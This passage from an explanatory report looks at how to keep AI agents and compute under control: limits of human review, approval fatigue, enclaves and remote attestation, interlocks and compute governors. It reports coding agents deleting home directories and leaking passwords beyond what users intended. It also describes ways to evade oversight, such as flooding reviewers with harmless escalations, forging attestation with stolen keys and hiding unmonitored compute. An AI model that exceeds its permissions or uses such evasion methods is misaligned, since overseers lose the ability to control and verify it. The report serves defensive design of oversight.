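Reviewers caught the smallest share of bad requests in the experiment where those requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but the possibility matters for Case A, where only one in a thousand escalated payments is fraudulent. If reviewers there performed like Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 24 of the 173 frauds.

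### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed it in tests of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser held only two. Others accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

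The researchers then built a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a review screen shouldn't be judged by how quickly or confidently people use it. Yan's participants also reported feeling highly in control in every group, including the one that blocked the least.

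Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make them go away. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see, but that rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users' settings are more revealing, and suggest that fatigue eventually leads people to remove the review altogether. Among Claude Code's users, 62% have turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

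*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including deleted home directories and leaked passwords. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a command to run a setup script may look innocent, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The figures suggest that missing reviews are a more common problem than badly designed prompts, but they cannot give a failure rate for human review because people rarely publish a report when they refuse a bad command.

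Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this applies to AI agents. A reviewer in Case A who has never processed an invoice from start to finish may not know what a suspicious one looks like. The paper's evidence comes partly from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it is less direct than the evidence for fatigue.

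### When more review makes a system less safe

If attention runs out, asking about harmless actions uses up attention that a harmful one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 forbidden, and deliberately included many hard cases. A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules and a language model, and escalates those that reach a threshold. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is:

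*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 20% after 65 reviews.

A low threshold sends more dangerous actions to the reviewer but also tires the reviewer sooner. A high one lets more dangerous actions run without review. Turan tried different thresholds and found that the safest escalated well below 100% of actions:

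| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through | The same, with everything escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated the reviewer with the formula above instead of testing real people, and the result follows largely from that formula. The formula has no term for rest, so breaks don't improve the simulated reviewer's performance. It also starts from a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Their catch rate later fell to 5%, which matches the direction of Turan's curve but not its shape. Turan's percentages are therefore of little help in deciding how much an actual company should escalate.

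The mechanism is still plausible, and Case A would strain it badly. At 60 seconds a payment, a reviewer makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. Even the most durable reviewer in Turan's model starts to tire within the first hour.

Outsiders can also exploit fatigue by triggering many harmless escalations to wear a reviewer down before a harmful request arrives. In Turan's simulation, when the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions was enough for the harmful one to succeed 40% of the time. When the gate escalated 26%, the attack had no success until the attacker had added about 100. Limiting how many escalations any one supplier can cause would make such an attack harder.

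### Oversight as a legal duty

Many laws require human oversight without establishing whether the overseer can do the job. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, according to *Algorithmics* (2022), a law blog post. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. A duty of human oversight therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. It also lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility by blaming the person who approved the decision.

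Green wrote about government algorithms, but the argument also applies to Case A. The company could truthfully tell its auditors that a person reviews every large payment, even if its reviewers catch only one fraud in seven. If a large fraud got through, the company could dismiss the reviewer and leave the system unchanged.

Reviewers' performance can improve, however. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better information raised the share of unsafe requests that people refused from 45% to 76%. Under Green's proposal, which leaves room for such improvement, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before adoption. The equivalent for a company would be to measure its reviewers' performance before relying on them.

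Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so the ability to interrupt the system may be enough. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

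These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The payment agent in Case A would probably not count as high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. A provider could install a stop button and a warning about automation bias and still have reviewers who approve almost everything.

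### Making review work better

The most common proposal is to ask less often. Yan tested one version of this with a third group of participants, who set standing rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that was asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group's members without randomisation, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but fewer prompts clearly did not guarantee better decisions. *Approve What, Exactly?* similarly found, in simulations that assume a certain pattern of fatigue, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those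 that matter.

Software can select which actions people review. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and classifies each action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked both forbidden and unknown actions for one agent, the share of unsafe actions that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A company could instead block forbidden actions automatically and send only the unknown ones to people. Reviewers would then spend no time on clear violations, which software handles well.

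If an action can be undone, the review can also wait until the work is finished. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. The user makes one decision about the result instead of many about obscure commands. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user must still approve access to sensitive files in advance, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone. Case A's company could hold unusual payments in the same way until the evening, when a reviewer would notice that one new supplier was about to receive forty of them.

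Another weakness, which Mitchell and colleagues point out, is that an agent's user often has to supervise it while trying to finish the task. Separating the two roles addresses this. In Case A, the employee who assigned the task should not approve the resulting payments, because a separate reviewer has less reason to hurry and less to gain from approving them.

Adding a second reviewer for the largest payments makes bribery more expensive, but it helps less against inattention, because both reviewers can miss the same bad requests, as classifiers do. If each reviewer misses 24% of bad requests, both miss 6% when their mistakes are independent and 15% when *ρ* is 0.5. Two people who each miss 86%, like Anthropic's testers, would both miss about three-quarters even if their mistakes were independent. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is checking.

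A company can find out which kind of reviewers it has by mixing invented payments with known faults into their work, making sure none can reach the bank, and counting how many the reviewers refuse. If 1% of payments were tests, a reviewer would see about five in a shift and 100 in about a month. For a reviewer who catches 80% of the tests, 100 tests would be enough to estimate that rate to within about eight percentage points. The tests would also make bad payments less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. However, they measure only how well reviewers recognise the kinds of fraud that the test's author thought of.

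### What a person can judge

Human reviewers can use context that nobody entered into the system. A reviewer may know that the company closed a site last month and wonder why a caterer is still charging for lunches there. The invoice could match an approved supplier, a valid order and every limit, so a policy engine would let it through. The reviewer could miss the problem too, but someone who works with the site has some chance of catching it.

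A reviewer can also recognise that a request is strange without having seen one like it, and can telephone the supplier to ask about it. Somebody must write a fixed rule before it can catch such a request, and a classifier may do poorly on cases unlike its training examples. Reviewers can adopt a corrected rule quickly, since a message to the team is enough, though some will misread it and others will be off duty when it arrives.

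Some judgements depend on what a particular person wants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' ideas of a correct result were often subjective and changed as the agent worked, so no rule written in advance could have captured them. Human review can accommodate such judgements, but this flexibility makes it inconsistent. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments, and the pragmatic one judged 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one judged only 45 safe. Human reviewers may differ less or more than this, but they could still give different answers to two identical payments on different shifts.

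Human review can also give a decision legitimacy, because some decisions need somebody with the authority to make them and the duty to answer for them, even if a program would choose the same outcome. In Case B, a state might ask to exceed the cap for medical research. The treaty's members would be unlikely to let a classifier decide that. A council of their representatives would receive only a few requests a year and could take days over each, so it would not face the volume and time pressure that defeat payment reviewers. The council would still have to rely on someone else's measurement of how much computation the state had already used.

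## Enclaves: checks protected from the machine's operator

A software check isolated from the agent is still exposed to the people who run the machine. An enclave is meant to protect the check from them, although they can still switch the machine off.

### From measured loading to a signed payment

Suppose the company in Case A runs its payment gate on a cloud provider's servers. The gate applies the same rule as a policy engine. The company and its bank review the program, record its hash and then set up the gate in four steps:

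1. The processor hashes the program as it loads. The result is called a measurement.
2. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave stores in main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, the enclave's new public key and a random number from whoever will check the report. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
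4. A key server, which holds the key for signing payments, checks the report. If the signature is genuine, the firmware is current and the measurement matches the recorded hash, it encrypts the payment key so that only this enclave can unlock it.

Signing and checking the report is called remote attestation. It works because the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues certificates that link the chip's signatures to the manufacturer. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without the certificates, a verifier would know only that some key had signed the hash. Memory encryption doesn't stop the operator from observing which parts of memory the enclave uses and when.

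The bank now accepts only payment orders signed with the payment key. When the purchasing agent proposes to pay €8,000, the enclave evaluates the rule and signs the order if the rule allows it. If an administrator sends an order straight to the bank, the order lacks a valid signature. If the administrator edits the program and restarts it, the measurement changes and the key server withholds the key. The check is therefore a gate, provided the bank doesn't also accept orders by some older method, such as a manager's password.

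Whoever runs the key server could still misuse its copy of the payment key. To avoid this, the enclave could create the payment key itself and give the bank only the public half. If the machine broke, that key would be lost, so the company would need several enclaves, each with its own key. It would also need to prevent a single employee from registering new keys with the bank.

The operator keeps some influence even when the enclave works perfectly. The operator can switch it off, but this stops all payments, so none go through unchecked. Restarts are a subtler problem because the enclave has to save each supplier's total for the day outside its protected memory, and encryption does not prove that a saved total is the latest one. If the enclave restarted with an outdated total, it could approve payments beyond the €50,000 cap. The company could guard against this by having the bank keep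 its own total.

Corrections can be slower than with an ordinary software check. If the supplier list is part of the measured program, every change to the list produces a new measurement that the bank and the key server must approve. The company can keep the list separate and have two managers sign each version, which makes corrections quick but shifts some of the trust to those managers. If verifiers treat old firmware as insecure as soon as a patch appears, as Gloria Z argues they should, a gate that missed a security update would fail its next attestation, and supplier payments might stop until somebody installed the update.

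### Processes, virtual machines and accelerators

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect selected code and data within one application. A developer could put only the payment rule and the signing key in the enclave. The protected program can then be short enough to review thoroughly, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. However, developers have to design or modify their applications to use SGX. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and support existing systems into the early 2030s. Intel attributes the decision to demand for its newer technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

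TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server, can normally read their memory. With TDX or SEV-SNP, it still allocates memory and processor time but should be able to read only encrypted data. SEV-SNP also relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes this table as the protection for the memory's integrity.

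Existing software can run in a protected virtual machine with few changes, but the company then has to trust the complete operating system inside it. A flaw in that operating system could let an attacker alter the gate after attestation. Gloria Z recommends a minimal system without remote login or tools for installing software.

A fixed payment rule can run on the processor alone, but a language model that judges invoices usually needs an accelerator, which has its own memory. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to its accelerators. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the system encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerators and between accelerators. The verifier checks a report from the protected virtual machine and another from the accelerator.

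### What the protection costs

Most published measurements are of language models running in protected mode. The table gives the loss of throughput compared with the same hardware in normal mode. Where it lists a number of simultaneous requests, the accelerator can process at most that many together as a batch.

| Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 simultaneous requests | 34.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
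| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 64 simultaneous requests | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
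| One Nvidia H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

The H100 figures come from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which are larger than the table's because the researchers divide by the slower speed and the table divides by the normal one. In protected mode, the delay before the first word of an answer rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. The larger model's throughput stopped growing at 32 simultaneous requests in protected mode and at about 40 in normal mode.

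Software accounts for much of the variation. In protected mode, the standard software that Asad and Grunseid tested waits for each new piece of text to return from the accelerator before it continues. The patched version does other work while it waits. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in low overheads, but they also published the unflattering results and changed only the protection between paired runs. If the company in Case A needs 100 copies of a language model to judge its payments, a 3% loss would raise that to 104 copies and a 38.9% loss to 164.

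The loss also depends on the size of the workload. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4–8% on an H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same pattern on the newer H200. Loading a model is slow because all of it has to pass through the encrypted connection. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher in normal mode, so protection reduced it by 31–41%. A gate that keeps one classifier loaded avoids most of this loss.

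A gate that applies only fixed rules needs no accelerator. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured less than 20% extra latency for Llama 2 models running on Intel processors with SGX or TDX. If the whole governed path that Prifti and colleagues timed at 33.3 milliseconds slowed by a full 20%, it would take 40 milliseconds, and Case A would keep an average of about eight checkers busy instead of 6.7. This estimate is rough at best, because a payment gate spends more of its time reading and writing records than a language model does.

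Entering an enclave also takes time. With SGX, the processor switches modes each time a program calls the protected code and each time that code needs something from outside. A gate is therefore faster if it gathers all its facts first and enters once than if it leaves to fetch each fact. Protected virtual machines have a similar delay when they send work to an accelerator. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test with a small language model, each step of text generation used about 185 commands, which added 2.28 milliseconds to the normal 4.51.

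Attestation happens mainly at start-up, and Asad and Grunseid did not time it. If it took two seconds (an invented figure) and the gate then ran for a day, attestation would add about 0.1 microseconds to each of Case A's 17.28 million payments. If the bank required a new attestation for every payment, 400 attestations would be in progress at any moment.

Given these figures, a claim that enclaves enforce rules in nanoseconds cannot be true of a whole policy decision. A three-gigahertz processor completes three clock cycles in a nanosecond, enough for a step such as comparing two numbers it already holds. Tallam's policy engine needed thousands of nanoseconds just to evaluate its rules, and an enclave would not run the same code faster. The gate must also fetch the supplier's total, sign the order and write a log entry.

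### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation links a program's hash to a chip, but somebody still has to confirm that the program enforces the right rule. If the rule contains a mistake, the enclave also prevents the operator from correcting it. An auditor also needs to know that the program was built from the source code under review. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical program. Gloria Z notes that reproducible builds are not yet normal practice, and a complex language-model service would make them harder.

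The measurement can also omit something important. Gloria Z cites the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's enclave design, which emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. If the company in Case A left the gate's "log only" setting out of the measurement, an administrator could turn off enforcement without changing the attestation. Attestation at start-up also doesn't guarantee that the program stays unaltered while it runs.

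Enclaves also have the same oracle problem as smart contracts. In Case B, a correctly measured counting program would give the wrong total if the data centre sent it only some of the operations.

Attestation may also fail to establish which machine a client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with encryption. A client could verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. In Case A, a key server with the same weakness might check a genuine enclave and then send the payment key to another machine.

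The largest gap for Case B is work done outside the enclave. An inspector may verify one protected virtual machine while the same server's hypervisor runs a second, unmonitored one. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets its strict threshold at that total. The same 1% would need more than three years to reach Case B's cap of 10²⁵, but 10% could reach it in under four months.

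Unmonitored machines matter less in Case A, because they cannot pay anyone without the key. But a training run does not need a signature, so withholding a key from unapproved programs does not stop it. Stopping it would require chips that do not work without authorisation, with circuits that enforce the limit themselves.

### Attacks with cheap equipment

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks in which someone attaches a small device to a server. The newer servers in the table use DDR5 memory and the older ones use DDR4.

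| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Protection affected | Guarantee lost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | SGX on older servers | Attestation | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP on older servers | Integrity of protected memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical, plus control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on newer servers | Secrecy of keys, and attestation for SGX and TDX | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
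| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | Under $200 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on newer servers | Assurance that data is current, and attestation for TDX | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

WireTap takes less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company whose product uses enclaves. The Hacker News quotes Battering RAM's discoverers on its cost. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that someone can install in minutes, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* gives its price.

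"Out of scope" means that the manufacturers never promised to withstand this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail as out of scope. AMD announced no plans for mitigations against TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It responded the same way in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a physical attack reported by a team that included three of Battering RAM's researchers. These weaknesses would also be hard to fix with an update. Intel indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors, according to *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026).

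The manufacturers' position is consistent, but Chuang and colleagues point out that these products rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Earlier work had put the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. An operator who controls the building can now break an affected enclave for perhaps $1,000, plus skill and time.

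### Why one stolen key affects many machines

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports about any program on any computer, including one with no protection. A verifier that checks only whether a certified key signed the report cannot tell these from genuine ones. Extracting the key from one machine therefore casts doubt on every machine that such a verifier accepts.

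Repeating the fraud costs almost nothing. If an attacker extracts one key with $1,000 of equipment and uses that key to sign reports for 10,000 machines, the equipment costs ten cents per machine. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but first has to identify it.

The attack also affected Nvidia's accelerators, although it did not extract an Nvidia key. Chuang and colleagues showed that they could present an attestation from an accelerator in a different computer as their own. This let them pass the check while running AI workloads without protection. In Case A, a false report could cause the key server to release the payment key to an attacker's machine.

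A verifier can limit the harm by keeping a list of approved processors. Intel's reports contain an identifier for each processor, so 10,000 machines presenting the same identifier would attract attention. An attacker with a stolen key could still impersonate the machine it came from, but would need another key for each additional machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checks on a machine's location.

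### Attacks through software alone

Some recent attacks don't require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and forge their attestation reports. The researchers claim a 100% success rate.

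Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* describes two more attacks on SEV-SNP. Skyfall lets an attacker who controls the hypervisor read protected data. Mior also lets the attacker change memory and produce false attestation reports, but only if they control the server's start-up firmware as well. Researchers demonstrated both attacks in laboratory tests on AMD server processors.

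For Case A, these attacks may be more worrying than the physical ones, because some of the cloud provider's administrators already have the necessary access and would need no equipment. However, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that manufacturers can fix many software-level flaws through updates. The key server then has to reject machines that lack the update, which is one reason attestation reports include version numbers.

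### Monitoring AI under a treaty

Gloria Z wrote the 2026 assessment as part of a MIRI fellowship, and it does not necessarily represent the institute's views. Its first argument for enclaves is privacy. A data centre could run a language model, safety filters and a log of the computing used inside protected virtual machines. An inspector would verify, without reading anyone's conversations, that this exact software was running. Proving the same thing with zero-knowledge proofs would slow the model by several orders of magnitude.

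Commercial demand also favours enclaves. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for private AI services that use them, so companies already have a financial reason to solve many of the technical problems. Gloria Z hopes inspectors could build on these products. But a commercial service mainly has to deter a dishonest provider, whereas a treaty has to withstand a state with its own laboratories, access to the data centre and influence over chipmakers. Companies would gain little from protecting their products against such a state.

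Gloria Z concludes that current enclaves are too vulnerable for a treaty but does not consider the idea hopeless. Software errors and outdated firmware have known remedies, and reproducible builds and open chip designs are possible with enough effort. But there is no settled way to account for all the computation in a data centre, or to ensure that the few manufacturers that create the attestation keys can be trusted. Anyone who can certify a key could in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. Power measurements, network monitoring and surprise requests to repeat a computation might help with the accounting, but they would not make the manufacturers trustworthy.

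One reply is that attackers rarely get near the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* observes that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. A physical attack there would involve several people and probably leave traces. The essay recommends adding proof of custody to attestation, so that a verifier also learns who controls the processor. Intel has specified how operators can sign such a statement, but had not released the tools when the essay appeared. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, uses human witnesses to confirm where processors are, which is slow because they must check each one.

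A reader of the essay objected that this amounts to trusting the large cloud companies. The author replied that custody protects against physical attacks, but conceded that governments could still compel providers to cooperate. That trade-off is reasonable in Case A, where the company mainly fears its own employees and outsiders. In Case B, the operator's signature provides little assurance because the operator works for the state that the cap is meant to bind.

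Inspectors from other states would have to confirm custody instead. If each server held eight accelerators, Case B's 10,000 would fill 1,250 servers. At ten minutes a server, six inspectors could record every processor's identity and seal every cabinet in about 35 hours each. A yearly visit would not be enough because TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so the inspectors would also need cameras and seals they could trust between visits. Each state would have to accept the same intrusion at home. Inspectors who recorded every server in one building would still not know about a second building.

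Mutual inspection does not remove the dependence on manufacturers either. Gloria Z thinks states would probably refuse to rely only on chipmakers from one country. They could run the same counting program on processors from rival countries and compare the totals, which would differ if one processor gave a false count. Ritual's engineer writes that extra operators make a wrong result easier to detect, but that each one handling secret data is another place it can leak from. The states could therefore duplicate the counters fairly safely, but they would have good reason not to duplicate a developer's model or training data.

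## Hardware logic: circuits that hold or release

A circuit can stop a payment or a training run if it sits on the only path to the effect, whereas withholding a signing key can stop only the payment. An interlock is a circuit that sits between an AI system and something it can affect, such as a motor, a payment line or a signing key, and holds or releases individual actions. A compute governor is a circuit inside an AI accelerator that withholds computation from anyone without a valid licence. Case A calls for an interlock and Case B for a governor.

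### One payment through an interlock

Suppose the company in Case A keeps its payment-signing key in a small device with fixed circuits, and the bank accepts only orders signed with that key. The device normally waits with its signing circuit switched off. When an order arrives, the device enters a holding state and compares the amount with a limit of €20,000 built into its wiring. If the amount is within the limit, the device enters a released state, signs that one order and goes back to waiting. If the amount is higher, the device keeps holding until an employee turns a key switch on the front panel, and it discards the order if nobody does so within ten minutes.

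An €8,000 payment therefore goes through at once, while a €30,000 payment waits for the employee. An intruder who has taken over the agent, the policy engine and every administrator's account still cannot turn the switch. After a power cut, the device restarts in the waiting state, so it fails closed.

Comparing two numbers takes nanoseconds, but signing takes longer and the employee may take minutes. If one device handled all the payments in order, a large payment that waited a minute would delay 12,000 others. The company would need a separate device for large payments.

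This interlock doesn't check who receives the money. To compare accounts with the supplier list, it would need memory that somebody can update, and that person could add a fraudulent account. A daily cap would need a counter that keeps its value through a power cut. Each addition makes the device more like an ordinary computer, with more ways to go wrong, so interlocks work best for short rules that rarely change.

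Engineers learned from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, that replacing such circuits with software can be dangerous. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software for these checks. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that the Therac-20's software contained a similar error, which blew fuses but did not overdose anyone.

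The older machine's interlocks worked even though no one had found the programming error, because they only had to detect a dangerous combination, such as a powerful beam without the right equipment in its path. In Case A, the €20,000 limit would likewise stop a larger payment whether it came from a software error, a planted instruction or a thief. But a fraudulent invoice is harder to define in physical terms than a dangerous beam setting.

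### Ternary Logic's three circuit states

*Ternary Logic as Constitutional Substrate* proposes an interlock for AI and financial systems with three outcomes: proceed (+1), hold (0) and refuse (−1). A coprocessor would intercept the main processor's output before it reached a payment system or a machine. The coprocessor's circuits have no central clock. Each stage waits for a token, a valid piece of data, from the stage before it.

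If the evidence for a payment is complete, the coprocessor sends a token that lets the payment continue. If the coprocessor refuses the payment, it sends a signal that blocks the payment. If evidence is missing, such as a current record for the supplier, the coprocessor sends no token, and the next stage has nothing to act on. In the voltage scheme in *Ternary Logic Constitutional Survivability*, the full supply voltage means proceed, zero means refuse and half means hold.

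The project, which Lev Goukassian co-founded, claims that execution is "electrically impossible" during a hold, that no software command can override the hold, and that only native three-state hardware can provide this protection. Withholding a signal is a sound principle, but an ordinary two-state circuit can also do it by keeping its output off until approval arrives. The key-switch device, for example, has a holding state and uses ordinary electronics.

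A missing token is also ambiguous. These circuits normally pass through an empty state between one piece of data and the next, so an empty line could mean a deliberate hold, a routine gap or a fault. The payment stays blocked in all three cases, but an operator has to know whether to look for missing evidence or call an engineer. The project acknowledges that a hold is hard to distinguish from a deadlock.

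The hardware evidence comes from research on small circuits, including a ternary design that ran at 100 megahertz. The project's roadmap to production still starts with an estimated three to five years of developing a library of standard ternary circuits. Its claims about governance therefore describe a design, not the measured performance of a working gate.

The claim that nobody can override a hold also conflicts with the project's own table of time limits and override authorities:

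| Use | Longest hold | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | 50 milliseconds | A supermajority of the Technical Council |
| AI outputs | 100 milliseconds | The Technical Council, with the operator's input |
| Central bank digital currency | 1 hour | The central bank's protocol layer |
| Trade settlement | 24 hours | A panel of Stewardship Custodians |
| Supply chain checks | 72 hours | An automated process, with appeal to the Custodians |

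On a narrow reading, the claim means that the governed software cannot override the hold but authorised people can. Their decision must still reach the circuit as a signal, and anyone who can produce that signal can end a hold. The trading limit is especially hard to reconcile with human authority because the Technical Council needs seven of its nine members' votes, which nobody could collect in 50 milliseconds. Any override that fast would have to be automatic or approved in advance, so a program would in effect be applying it.

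*Ternary Logic Constitutional Survivability*, the project's own stress test, discusses weaknesses more openly. It lists emergency overrides as a way to bypass the hold and warns that business pressure will make them routine. It assumes that one custodian can process about 100 alerts an hour, and that the system reduces scrutiny when alerts exceed 1,000 an hour. If Case A's coprocessor held 1% of payments, it would produce 7,200 alerts an hour. The stress test also estimates that equipment for various low-level and physical attacks would cost between $500 and $100,000, but it doesn't explain how it reached these figures.

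### A licence to compute

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a compute governor with three parts. A licence states how much work a chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The chip starts in a locked state, moves to a running state when it receives a valid licence, and locks again when the meter reaches the licensed amount.

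Suppose a data centre in Case B requests one day's computation for a chip. The licence provider signs a message containing the chip's identity, a licence number and the permitted amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, so the data centre cannot write its own licence. It also checks that the licence names that chip, which prevents the data centre from copying the licence to other chips, and that the licence number is higher than the last one it used, which prevents the data centre from using a licence twice. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a constant connection to the provider.

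Some of the parts already exist. Intel On Demand, a commercial product, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. Nvidia's H100 accelerators have counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power, which a governor could use. Ansari considers reusing these counters the cheapest approach but also the weakest against a determined attacker, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

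A throttle may also slow a violation without preventing it. Ansari describes a proposal that would cut a chip's performance to 1% of normal when its licence expires. The 10,000 chips in Case B would then need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, instead of less than twelve days. That would give inspectors time to act, but the run could still exceed the cap.

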